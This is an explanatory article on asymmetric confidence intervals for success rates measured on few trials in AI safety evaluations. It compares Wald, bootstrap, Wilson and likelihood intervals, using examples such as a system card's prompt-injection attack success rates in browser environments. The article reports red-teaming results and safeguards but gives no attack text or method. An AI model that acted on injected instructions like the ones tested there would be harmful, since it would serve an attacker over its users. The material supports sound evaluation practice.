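# Asymmetric confidence intervals for success rates measured on few trials in AI safety evaluations

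## What does an error bar on a success rate mean, and why are so many safety rates measured on few trials?

A success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds. In AI safety testing, the attempt might be an attack on a language model or one run of a task that tests for a dangerous capability. For an attack, "success" means that the model misbehaved, so its developer hopes for a low rate. Testers can't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it with the observed rate k/n, where k is the number of successes in n trials. An error bar, or interval, around the observed rate shows which true rates are reasonably consistent with the count. The usual error bar extends equally far up and down, which works for a result near 50% on several hundred trials but not for one near 0% or 100% on a few dozen, because the true rate can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. Statisticians have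 had intervals that extend further on one side since the 1920s, and particle physicists routinely use them when measuring how often a detector registers a particle.

### A reported rate of zero

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, the report of test results published with the model, includes an attack success rate of 0%. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model reads while it works, such as a web page. Anthropic ran the model in 129 browser environments, each with an attack that the model was certain to view, and gave the attacker ten attempts in each. A program inside the environment checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic tested the model with extended thinking on and off, and for each setting the attacker succeeded in 0 of 1,290 attempts, or 0 of 129 environments.

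The zero success rate holds only with "auto mode", two safeguards that screen incoming material for injected instructions and block dangerous actions. With all safeguards removed, which Anthropic does not offer to users, attacks succeeded in 3.70% of attempts with thinking, breaking 11 scenarios, and 4.30% without thinking, breaking 15. With auto mode on, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.08% of attempts, or one in 1,290, so the two models' results with auto mode differ by one successful attack. Anthropic prints the best score in each column in bold and notes underneath that the ranking ignores the margin of error.

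A result of 0% records the count exactly but gives little information about the true rate, because 0 of 20, 0 of 129 and 0 of 1,290 all come out as 0%. If the attempts were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 1 in 2,000 would still have about a 50% chance of failing all 1,290 times. The percentage also doesn't show which sample size to use. It should be 1,290 if each attempt brings fresh information, but something closer to 129 if the ten attempts at each page mostly repeat each other.

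Some of this detail is lost when the number is reported elsewhere. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, a news report on the card, gave the 0% and the 129 scenarios and noted that the zero requires auto mode. It did not mention the ten attempts per scenario or any interval. Anthropic had disclosed more about sample size for an earlier set of browser results. It stated that each bar in its chart of attack success rates (1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 with the newest safeguards) was based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts.

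### Why testers run so few trials

More trials would shrink the uncertainty, but the main obstacle is their cost. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, trace part of that cost to writing the questions. Older benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) have hundreds or thousands of fairly easy items, and current models answer most of them correctly. Harder items need experts. Labelling the 510 legal contracts in CUAD took an estimated $2 million of labour by law students and experienced attorneys, or roughly $3,900 per contract. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, which still has only about 300 problems. MLE-Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and the AIME mathematics test has 15 problems.

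Expert-written tasks also become less useful as models improve. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. In May 2026, METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update that November, concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

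Running the tasks also costs money, especially when the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools towards a goal. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median price of running one agent through eight benchmarks at about $800, but prices vary a lot. *EarlyEval* (2026) cites a single pass over one software benchmark, SWE-bench Multimodal, that cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three models, and a development team may want dozens of passes. A small number of papers therefore study how to manage with even fewer trials. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) tests how well an agent's success rate can be estimated from 10%, 20% or 50% of the tasks in a benchmark, using ten agent benchmarks of 45 to 607 tasks. For SWE-bench Mini, which has 50 tasks, 10% is five tasks.

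Checking the results takes more time. METR launches six runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory these take a day, but with restarts, searches for cheating and human review of every flagged run, the process usually takes at least one to two weeks. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe the same bottleneck at the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. A record of one long run can fill hundreds of pages that only a subject expert can judge, and a single research task they examined produced almost 13 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They conclude that evaluators can run relatively few repetitions, and they concede that their own software for reading such records does not make a small number of runs statistically sufficient.

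Splitting an evaluation into categories leaves fewer trials in each. The 300 FrontierMath problems fall into 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems. Bowyer and colleagues argue that a large benchmark does not make up for small categories, because questions from different sub-tasks do not share one success rate. The Opus 5 card has separate prompt-injection tests for coding (40 scenarios) and computer use (14 scenarios). In the computer-use test, each scenario in which an attack succeeds moves the scenario-level rate by seven percentage points.

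Safety testing is also difficult because the rates of most interest lie close to 0% or 100%. METR publishes the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time, but not the length for 99%, partly because an accurate 99% figure would need many more tasks and partly because a few faulty tasks would distort it much more.

### From a true rate to a count

The standard description of such data is the binomial model. It assumes that every trial succeeds with the same probability p and that the outcome of one trial has no influence on another. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is then

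P(k) = n! / (k! (n − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The fraction with the factorials is the number of orders in which k successes can occur among n trials, and the remaining factors give the probability of each order. Real evaluations can violate both of the formula's assumptions, that trials are independent and that they all have the same probability of success. For example, the successful attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards (roughly 48 of 1,290 with thinking on) all occurred in 11 scenarios.

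Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and a tester makes 20 attempts. The formula gives a 36% chance of no successes, 38% of one, 19% of two, 6% of three, and 1.6% of four or more. More than a third of such evaluations would therefore report a success rate of 0%. In general, the number of successes in n trials has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). The observed rate is that number divided by n, so its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n), and halving it takes four times as many trials.

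The examples from here on use two results, 0 of 20 and 1 of 20. A sample of 20 is realistic, since Bowyer and colleagues illustrate their argument with a 20-question test of tool use from the software company LangChain.

### From a count back to the rate

A tester, by contrast, knows the count k but not the rate p. With k fixed at its observed value, the binomial formula becomes a function of p called the likelihood, which gives the probability of the observed count at each possible rate. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the value of p at which the likelihood is highest. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood, k/p − (n − k)/(1 − p), to zero gives p = k/n, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is the observed rate.

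The ratio of a likelihood curve's heights at two rates is useful, but the area under the curve is meaningless, so Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, a course for particle physicists, warns against treating the likelihood as a probability distribution for p. For 0 of 20, the area is 1/21, whereas a probability distribution must have an area of 1. The table therefore gives heights relative to the top of each curve.

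| True rate | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 0 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.012 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 1 of 20 | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.018 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| 0 of 20 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.012 | <0.001 | <0.001 | <0.001 |

For 10 of 20, the likelihood curve is symmetric about 50%, and its logarithm is close to a parabola. The log-likelihood drops by 0.41 between 50% and 40% and by 1.74 between 50% and 30%, while a parabola with the same curvature at the top would drop by 0.40 and 1.60. A parabola is the log-likelihood of a measurement with bell-shaped (Gaussian) errors, and people designed symmetric error bars for such measurements.

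The likelihood curve for 1 success in 20 trials is lopsided. It peaks at a true rate of 5%. At 10%, the likelihood is still 72% of its maximum, but at 0% it is zero, because an attack that never works could not have produced the one success. An error bar with equal arms therefore misrepresents the curve, whatever cutoff is used.

When the result is 0 of 20, the likelihood is (1 − p)²⁰, which is highest at the edge, p = 0, and falls as p rises. The slope of its logarithm is −20 at that edge and never reaches zero, so setting the slope to zero finds no peak. The maximum-likelihood estimate is 0% only because a rate can't be negative. The likelihood can still show that a true rate of 20% fits badly, since it would produce 0 of 20 only 1.2% of the time, compared with 82% for a true rate of 1%.

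### Confidence level and coverage

A confidence interval turns this kind of comparison into a rule. In Cousins's formulation, the interval contains every possible true rate for which the observed count would not be an extreme outcome. The confidence level sets which outcomes count as extreme. At 95%, they are the most extreme 5%. There are several defensible ways to rank outcomes by how extreme they are, so there are several kinds of interval for the same count.

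The percentage attached to a confidence interval refers to repeated evaluations. Suppose a laboratory runs the same 20-trial evaluation thousands of times on the same model. The true success rate stays the same, but the number of successes varies between runs, and so does the interval. Coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true rate, and the nominal level is the coverage claimed for them, such as 95%.

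How often a rule's intervals contain the true rate, called its coverage, depends on the true rate itself, which the tester does not know. Consider a crude rule for 20 trials that takes the observed rate plus or minus 12 percentage points. If the true rate is 5%, the interval contains it whenever the count is three or lower, which happens in 98% of evaluations. If the true rate is 50%, the count has to be between 8 and 12, which happens in only 74%. Better rules reduce this variation but don't remove it, because 20 trials have only 21 possible counts, so a rule can produce at most 21 different intervals.

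Coverage, as Cousins stresses, is a property of the whole set of intervals that a rule would generate, and any one interval in a published table either contains the true rate or does not. Someone who knows from thousands of earlier trials that a rate is near 0.1% would put little faith in a new interval that starts at 1%, even though the rule behind it has 95% coverage. Saying "the rate lies in this range with 95% probability" requires a Bayesian credible interval, which in turn requires a prior that specifies how plausible each rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues note that people commonly read confidence intervals as if they were credible intervals. Cousins thinks much confusion would have been avoided if the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals, had called them "coverage intervals".

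The width of an error bar also depends on what would be repeated. When METR (2026) released an enlarged set of time-horizon tasks in January, it explained that its earlier intervals for the growth trend referred to a repetition with entirely new tasks. Such intervals generally need to be wider than those for rerunning the old tasks. For the browser test of Opus 5, a repetition could likewise mean ten new attempts at the same 129 environments or a new set of environments.

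Wide, lopsided intervals already appear in AI reporting. In a note on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and stressed that the error bars should be taken seriously. The interval extends about five times as far above the estimate as below it.

Readers comparing error bars from AI and physics have to check the confidence level first, because AI reports mostly use 95% and physicists mostly use 68% (more exactly 68.27%, the share of a bell curve that lies within one standard deviation of its centre). For a bell curve, the 95% bar is 1.96 times as long, so a physicist's bar looks about twice as precise on identical data. When the arms are unequal, doubling a 68% bar does not give the 95% bar. For 3 successes in 10 trials, Cousins calculates a 68% interval from 14.2%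 to 50.8%. The same method at 95% gives 6.7% to 65.2%, which lengthens the lower arm by a factor of about 1.5 and the upper by about 1.7.

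## Why does the usual symmetric error bar fail near 0% and 100%?

The usual symmetric error bar is the Wald interval, named after the statistician Abraham Wald. At the 95% level it is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ ("p-hat") is the observed rate k/n. The square root is the estimated standard error, an estimate of how much the observed rate would vary between repeated evaluations. Bowyer and colleagues list several recent works that recommend or use this formula for language models, among them the technical report on Meta's Llama 3.

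### Two derivations

One derivation uses the central limit theorem: the average of many independent measurements approximately follows a bell curve, even if the single measurements do not. The observed rate is such an average, with each success scored 1 and each failure 0, and has mean p and standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). A quantity that follows a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time. In about 95% of evaluations, therefore,

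|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The unknown rate p also appears under the square root, where the Wald interval replaces it with the observed rate p̂. Slutsky's theorem justifies this swap as the number of trials n grows without limit, but it doesn't establish whether 20 or 200 trials are enough.

The other derivation starts from the log-likelihood, k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p), and fits a parabola to its peak. The second derivative at the peak is −n/(p̂(1 − p̂)), so the parabola with the same height and curvature is

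ln L(p) ≈ ln L(p̂) − (p − p̂)²/(2s²), where s² = p̂(1 − p̂)/n

A measurement with Gaussian errors and standard deviation s has exactly this parabolic log-likelihood, and going 1.96 s to each side of the estimate gives the Wald interval again. Strimmer Lab's *Quadratic approximation and normal asymptotics*, a set of university lecture notes, works through an example with 21 successes in 30 trials. There, s is 8.4 percentage points and the interval runs from 53.6% to 86.4%. The parabola drops by 1.92 at both ends of that interval, while the real log-likelihood drops by 1.7 at the lower end and 2.7 at the upper, so the fit is already somewhat off at an observed rate of 70%.

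The Wald interval approximates the log-likelihood with a parabola, which fits poorly for 1 success in 20 trials because the likelihood curve is lopsided. At the interval's upper end, 14.6%, the parabola implies a likelihood of 15% of the maximum, but the actual likelihood is still 39% of the maximum.

With 0 successes in 20 trials, the likelihood has no level peak to fit, so the derivation does not apply. Putting p̂ = 0 into the formula for s² anyway gives a standard error of zero.

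### The standard error at the wrong rate

Both derivations use the standard error at the observed rate. Cousins, Hymes and Tucker (2009), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter*, identify this as the mistake and rank the Wald interval among the worst popular methods, if not the worst.

A confidence interval should contain every true rate that fits the observed count. If an attack's true success rate were 20%, the rate observed in 20 trials would have a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. A result of 1 in 20, or 5%, is 15 points away, which is 1.7 standard deviations, so 20% belongs in a 95% interval. The Wald interval excludes 20% because it uses the standard error for a true rate of 5%, which is only 4.9 points, so the same gap is 3.1 standard errors. The binomial formula supports including 20%, because an attack with that success rate would produce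 one success or none in 6.9% of 20-trial evaluations, well above the 2.5% that a 95% interval normally allows in each tail.

With 0 successes in 20 trials, the estimated standard error is zero, so the error bar excludes every rate above 0%, however small. But if the true rate were 10%, the measured rate would have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so a result of 0% would be only 1.5 standard deviations below the true rate.

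Edwin Wilson fixed this in 1927 by using each candidate rate's own standard error, which still requires only a square root. Cousins considers the Wald interval obsolete since then, except for "hallway estimates". Some people in particle physics and astrophysics have used its collapse at zero to argue for Bayesian intervals in general. Cousins calls that silly because the Wald interval does not follow the reasoning behind confidence intervals.

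### One success, no successes

For 20 trials, the 95% Wald intervals are:

| Successes | Observed rate | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 5% | −4.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | 10% | −3.1% | 23.1% |
| 3 | 15% | −0.6% | 30.6% |
| 4 | 20% | 2.5% | 37.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 28.1% | 71.9% |

The same happens near 100%. An result of 19 successes in 20 trials gives an interval of 85.4% to 104.6%, and 20 in 20 gives an interval containing only 100%. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) objects to single-point intervals because nobody can be certain of a rate after a finite sample. *Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) reports that the symmetric interval includes impossible rates, such as −4.6%, whenever there are one, two or three successes in 14 or more trials.

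Software often cuts the interval off at zero, but this only improves its appearance. For 1 of 20, the interval becomes 0% to 14.6%. It still includes 0%, which is impossible given one success, and its upper end is as low as before. Coverage doesn't change either, because a true rate can't be negative. Switching to the t-distribution, a common remedy for small samples, doesn't help with 0 of 20. It raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.09, but the standard error is still zero.

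An attack with a true success rate of 5% fails all 20 times in 36% of evaluations. In those evaluations, the Wald interval has zero width at 0% and misses the true rate, so its coverage can't exceed 64%. Its exact coverage is 63.9%, compared with the nominal 95%.

Nearly all of the misses are in the same direction. In this example, the interval lies entirely below the true rate in 36% of evaluations and entirely above it in 0.3%. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (Gillibert, Bénichou and Falissard, 2021) shows that as the true rate approaches zero, the chance that the interval lies below it approaches 100%. For an attack success rate, this error is dangerous because it makes the model look safer than it is.

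### Why resampling collapses too

Instead of a formula, many evaluators use the bootstrap, which estimates variation by resampling the data. For 20 trials, a computer draws 20 outcomes at random from the 20 observed ones, putting each back before the next draw, and records the success rate. It repeats this thousands of times. The percentile bootstrap then takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded rates as the ends of a 95% interval.

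If all 20 outcomes are failures, every bootstrap resample also consists of 20 failures. Every resampled rate is then 0%, and so are both percentiles that bound the interval. Taking more resamples doesn't help. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 per dataset, and their bootstrap error bars still had zero width for some models on the second AIME mathematics test of 2025.

The bootstrap fails for the same reason as the Wald interval. Resampling yes-or-no outcomes simulates new evaluations whose true rate equals the observed rate, so the bootstrap also measures variation at the wrong rate. With 1 success in 20, the percentile bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 15%, almost the same as a Wald interval cut off at zero. Gillibert and colleagues found that the percentile bootstrap was slightly less biased than the Wald interval, and that another common version, the basic bootstrap, was more biased.

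*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (Anglin, 2026) proposes a simple fix, adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data before resampling. For 0 successes in 20 trials, resampling then draws from 22 outcomes, one of them a success, and the interval runs from 0% to about 14%. In Anglin's simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true rate at least about 95% of the time at every rate and sample size shown, while adding two of each overcorrected.

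### Simulated evaluations

This matters more when true rates are often extreme. Bowyer and colleagues tested intervals on simulated evaluations with independent questions. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%, and for each rate generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. Because they had set the true rates, they could measure coverage directly.

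With 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, which is the coverage a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96 would give if the normal approximation were exact. Coverage was lower on smaller datasets, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals and simple Bayesian intervals came close to 95% even on small datasets.

The shortfall of 2.5 points at 100 questions is an average over all true rates, and only a tenth of the simulated rates were below 5% or above 95%. The binomial formula gives the coverage at any single rate. With 100 questions, the Wald interval contains the true rate 88% of the time when that rate is 5%, and 63% of the time when it is 1%. Safety evaluations where the hoped-for rate is near zero are much closer to these cases than to the average.

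Bowyer and colleagues also computed intervals for real results on LangChain's 20-question typewriter test, in which a model spells out strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. Some of the Wald bars extended below 0% or above 100%, and others had no width.

Anglin's simulations of June 2026 concern text classification, where a researcher compares a model's labels with human ones. They covered true rates from 50% to 95% and samples of 10 to 250. At a true rate of 95% and a sample of 20, estimated coverage was 66% for both the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap. (The exact Wald coverage is 63.9%, the same as for a true rate of 5%, so the gap between 66% and 63.9% is simulation noise.) With a sample of 10, coverage fell to 40% for the Wald interval and 38% for the bootstrap.

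Anglin argues that a sample of 20 texts is realistic because the relevant sample for validating a classifier is often much smaller than the dataset. Recall, the share of true instances that a classifier finds, depends only on the texts that humans marked as instances. If 5% of 400 labelled texts are instances, the sample size for recall is 20. The same applies to any AI safety rate measured on a rare subset, such as the share of harmful requests that a monitor catches.

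### The case for the symmetric bar

Evan Miller of Anthropic makes the best-known case for the symmetric error bar in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). Miller observes that most published evaluations had no error bars, and that developers customarily put the highest score in bold without testing whether the lead was more than noise. One easy formula is a big improvement on that practice. Miller suggests reporting the number of questions and putting the standard error in parentheses under each score.

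The usual formula has advantages besides simplicity. Its general version computes the standard error from the spread of the scores, so it also works for partial credit and other scores that are not yes or no. Methods built for counts of successes, such as Wilson's, do not apply as directly to such scores. Standard errors are also easy to combine. If two laboratories test two models independently and each publishes a standard error, any reader can compute the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Two asymmetric intervals can't be combined that simply. Miller extends the same approach to questions that come in related groups and to two models that answer the same questions, and regards bootstrapping as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated.

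In simulations, the normal approximation works well on large question sets with middling scores. Engineers at the job-search company Indeed published results in July 2026 from simulating a model with a true accuracy of 70% on 200 inputs, with five runs per input. The normal approximation covered the true accuracy 94.7% of the time, and a bootstrap that resampled whole inputs covered it 95.2% of the time. The difference is within the noise of 2,000 simulated trials. Indeed prefers the bootstrap for other metrics but says the choice makes little difference for accuracy. It did not test accuracies near 0% or 100%.

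Bowyer and colleagues don't dispute that the symmetric bar is usually sufficient when its assumptions hold. They argue that evaluators can't easily tell whether the assumptions hold, and that better intervals are just as easy to compute and no worse on large datasets.

### Counting successes and failures

Miller's condition for using the formula is a large number of questions, but a symmetric bar can still fail when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Miller's smallest illustration has 164 questions and invented scores of 83.6% and 86.7%, which correspond to about 27 and 22 wrong answers, enough for a symmetric bar to be roughly right. But only one of 1,290 browser attack attempts succeeded against the older Claude Opus 4.8 with safeguards on. Even if all the attempts were independent, the Wald interval would run from −0.07% to 0.23%, which includes impossible negative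 rates.

When successes are rare and there are many trials, the coverage of the Wald interval depends almost entirely on the expected number of successes, np. The table gives the limiting values for a 95% interval, which should miss the true rate 2.5% of the time on each side.

| Expected successes | Coverage | Interval entirely below the true rate | Interval entirely above it |
|---|---|---|---|
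| 1 | 63.2% | 36.8% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 79.7% | 19.9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 87.0% | 12.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 92.6% | 6.7% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 94.8% | 3.9% | 1.3% |

With 20 expected successes, total coverage is nearly right, but the interval is still three times as likely to fall below the true rate as above it. Gillibert and colleagues found that the error rates on both sides were still off target at 32 expected successes, and that for a fixed expected number of successes, a larger sample makes the bias slightly worse. With five expected successes, for example, coverage is 89% for 20 trials at a true rate of 25% and 87% for 1,000 trials at a true rate of 0.5%. For rates near 100%, the same applies to failures.

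Statistics textbooks have long given rules for when the symmetric interval can be used, most often that np and n(1 − p) should both be at least 5, or at least 10. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, collected the rules from 11 popular textbooks and found them unreliable. A rule stated in terms of p can't be checked, because p is the unknown true success rate. It can be checked with the observed rate in place of p, but passing that check doesn't guarantee nominal coverage, because coverage is an average over all the counts the evaluation could have produced, including those that would fail the check.

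Even when the true rate satisfies the rules, coverage can be well below 95%. For large samples, Brown and colleagues found that the lowest coverage was 87.0% when at least 5 successes and 5 failures were expected, and 90.5% when at least 10 of each were expected. Coverage can fall short even at a true rate of 50%. With 40 trials, and so 20 expected successes and 20 expected failures, it is 91.9%.

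Coverage also changes erratically as the number of trials grows. For a true rate of 0.5%, Brown and colleagues calculate that it climbs to 94.5% at 591 trials and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The extra trial lowers the upper end of the interval for a single success from 0.5006% to 0.4997%, which excludes the true rate. About 15% of evaluations of this size produce exactly one success, so coverage falls by about 15 percentage points. Similar jumps occur when the number of trials is fixed and the true rate changes slightly. With 100 trials, coverage is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% and 91.1% at 10.7%.

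For these reasons, no number of successes or failures guarantees a reliable Wald interval, but the count of the rarer outcome is the best quick check on a published error bar. If there are dozens of both successes and failures, and the trials are independent, a symmetric bar is unlikely to mislead much. With fewer than about ten of either, the bar is likely to be too short on the side facing 50%, and if one outcome never occurred, the bar has zero width. An evaluator who has the raw counts doesn't need this check and can compute a better interval from them.

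## How do physicists read asymmetric errors from a likelihood, and do those errors cover the true rate?

Particle physicists usually take the error bar from the log-likelihood curve itself, whereas the Wald interval fits a parabola to the curve. If the curve is lopsided, the two arms of the error bar have different lengths, and physicists report them separately. *Asymmetric Errors* (Barlow, Brazzale and Volobouev, 2025) collects recent examples of this notation, including measurements of the Higgs boson's width (a property related to how quickly it decays) from two large detectors at the CERN laboratory. ATLAS measured the width as 4.5 MeV, with errors of +3.3 and −2.5, and CMS measured it as 3.2 MeV, with errors of +2.4 and −1.7.

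### The log-likelihood drop rule

The log-likelihood for k successes in n trials peaks at the observed rate k/n. Physicists find the rates on either side where the log-likelihood is 1/2 below its peak, and use them as the ends of an approximate 68% interval. For a 95% interval, the drop is 1.92. Barlow (2019), in *Practical statistics for particle physics*, describes the procedure as drawing a horizontal line 1/2 below the peak and seeing where it crosses the curve.

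For a success rate, the interval contains every p for which

k ln(p̂/p) + (n − k) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)) ≤ d

where p̂ is the observed rate and d is 0.5 or 1.92. (With no successes the first term is zero, and with no failures the second is.) The equation for the two ends has no simple solution in general, but a computer can find them by trying values of p.

With 1 success in 20 trials, the likelihood peaks at a rate of 5%. The log-likelihood is 0.50 below its peak at 1.5% and 11.4%, so a physicist would report 5.0% with errors of +6.4 and −3.5 percentage points. The Wald error at the same confidence level is ±4.9 points. At 95%, the likelihood interval runs from 0.3% to 20.2%, and the Wald interval from −4.6% to 14.6%.

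With 0 successes in 20 trials, the likelihood peaks at p = 0, the lowest possible rate, so the interval can only extend upward. The log-likelihood is 20 ln(1 − p), which has dropped by 1.92 when p = 1 − exp(−1.92/20) = 9.2%. The 95% interval is therefore 0% to 9.2%, while the Wald interval has zero width.

| Successes in 20 trials | 68% likelihood interval | 95% likelihood interval |
|---|---|---|
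| 0 | 0% to 2.5% | 0% to 9.2% |
| 1 | 1.5% to 11.4% | 0.3% to 20.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% to 18.0% | 1.7% to 27.8% |
| 3 | 8.2% to 24.1% | 4.0% to 34.4% |
| 10 | 39.0% to 61.0% | 29.1% to 70.9% |

A drop in the log-likelihood corresponds to a ratio of likelihoods. The interval for a drop of 1/2 contains every rate whose likelihood is at least e^(−0.5), or 61%, of the maximum likelihood. For a drop of 1.92, the threshold is 14.7%.

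Barlow advises physicists to report a single symmetric error when the upper and lower errors are nearly equal. A result of 4.56 with errors of +1.61 and −1.59 should become 4.6 ± 1.6, because the extra digits are not meaningful and unequal errors are awkward to combine later. By that advice, 10 successes in 20 trials can have a symmetric error bar, but 1 success in 20 needs an asymmetric one.

Physicists use plus-and-minus notation for intervals from this rule, but Barlow and colleagues point out that they also use it for the spread of a measurement around a fixed true value, which can reverse the long and short arms. In their example, a device errs upward as often as downward, but typically by 5 units upward and only 1 unit downward. If it reads 11.7, the true value could easily be 5 units lower, because the device may have overshot, but it is unlikely to be much more than 1 unit higher.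 The confidence interval therefore has its long arm downward, even though the spread has its long arm upward.

### MINOS and HESSE

Physicists mostly know the rule as MINOS, a routine in the fitting program Minuit. F. James and M. Roos described Minuit in 1975, and papers on coverage still cite their article, including *Under-coverage in high-statistics counting experiments with finite MC samples* (2024). *MINUIT* (James, 1994) is the program's full CERN reference manual for "function minimization and error analysis".

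Minuit offers two kinds of error. HESSE computes the second derivatives of the log-likelihood at its peak and assumes that the curve is a parabola, so its errors are symmetric. For a success rate, the HESSE error is the Wald standard error. MINOS follows the actual curve away from the peak on each side until it crosses the required level. The HESSE error usually lies between the two MINOS errors. For 1 success in 20 trials, the HESSE error is 4.9 percentage points, and the MINOS errors are 3.5 points below the estimate and 6.4 above it.

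When a fit has several unknown quantities, as most physics fits do, MINOS refits all the others at each candidate value of the one being measured, so its interval is a profile-likelihood interval. The binomial model has only one unknown, the success rate, so there is nothing to refit, and the MINOS interval is the likelihood interval in the table.

According to *Non-linearities*, a chapter of the Minuit documentation, Minuit's methods for calculating errors agree exactly only if the fitted model is linear in its parameters or the amount of data is infinite. A gap between the HESSE and MINOS errors therefore warns that the sample is too small for the parabolic approximation, but it doesn't show that the MINOS error is right.

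### Staying in range and changing the scale

The likelihood interval never includes an impossible rate, because the likelihood is defined only for rates between 0% and 100%. If there is at least one success, the interval also excludes 0%, because the log-likelihood falls without limit as p approaches zero and so crosses the cutoff at some rate above zero. A Wald interval truncated at zero still includes 0%.

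The interval also doesn't depend on the scale used for the rate. Statisticians often use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which run from minus infinity to plus infinity instead of from 0 to 1. A rate of 5% becomes −2.94. Changing the scale moves the points of the likelihood curve sideways but doesn't change their heights, and the rule depends only on heights. For 1 success in 20, the 95% interval in log-odds is −5.83 to −1.37, which converts back to the same 0.3% to 20.2%.

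The Wald interval lacks this property. For 1 success in 20 trials, the standard error of the log-odds is 1.03, so a symmetric 95% interval runs from −4.96 to −0.93, which converts to 0.7% to 28.2%. The same method applied directly to the success rate gave −4.6% to 14.6%. With no successes, the estimated log-odds are minus infinity and the formula fails, so users have to adjust the data, for example by adding half a success and half a failure.

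Which arm of the interval is longer also depends on the scale. For 1 success in 20 trials, the 95% likelihood interval extends 15.2 percentage points above the estimate and 4.7 below it. In log-odds, the same interval extends 1.6 above and 2.9 below. Changing the scale changes the asymmetry but not the set of rates the interval contains.

### Why a drop of one half?

The cutoffs come from the case of a measurement with Gaussian errors, where the log-likelihood is a parabola. It falls below its peak by 1²/2 = 0.5 at one standard deviation and by 1.96²/2 = 1.92 at 1.96 standard deviations. In this case, the rule gives the usual symmetric interval, which has exactly the right coverage.

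Physicists use the same drops in log-likelihood when the curve isn't a parabola, and an informal argument supports them. If some change of scale made the measurement Gaussian, with the same standard deviation whatever the true value, a drop of 1/2 would give a correct 68% interval on that scale. Changing the scale affects neither the drop nor whether the interval contains the true value, so the interval would be equally correct on the original scale, even if nobody knew which change of scale was needed.

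The formal justification is a theorem that Samuel Wilks published in 1938. It concerns twice the drop in log-likelihood between the peak and the true rate,

D = 2 [ln L(p̂) − ln L(p)]

which varies between evaluations because the count varies. As the number of trials grows, the distribution of D approaches that of the square of a standard Gaussian variable, known as the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Such a variable is at most 1 in 68.3% of cases and at most 3.84 in 95%, and half of those values are the drops of 0.5 and 1.92. *Practical Statistics for Particle Physicists* (2015) puts the theorem's conditions roughly as follows: the best estimate does not fall on the boundary of the possible values, and the likelihood becomes more and more Gaussian as data accumulate.

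An evaluation with few trials and a low success rate meets neither condition. If the true rate is 10% and there are 20 trials, the estimate is 0%, on the boundary, in 12.2% of evaluations, and D is then 4.21. The theorem's chi-square distribution gives a 4.0% chance of a value at least that large, but the binomial formula gives 13.3%. The informal argument also fails, because 20 trials allow only 21 observed rates, and no change of scale turns 21 separate values into a continuous bell curve.

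Cousins stresses that the rule is a large-sample approximation and that even an estimate close to a boundary can cause problems. The lectures include "We used Delta-likelihood contours so there was no Gaussian approximation" in a list of unsound statements. Using the actual likelihood curve avoids assuming that it is a parabola, but the cutoff still comes from the Gaussian case.

The drop rule's cutoff can be wrong even for continuous measurements. Cousins describes an instrument whose Gaussian error is always 20% of the true value. If it reads 10.0, the drop rule gives a 68% interval from 8.10 to 11.9, while the exact interval runs from 8.33 to 12.5. For 3 successes in 10 trials, the rule gives 17% to 45%. The Clopper-Pearson method, whose coverage never falls below the stated level, gives a wider interval of 14% to 51%.

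### Coverage with 20 trials

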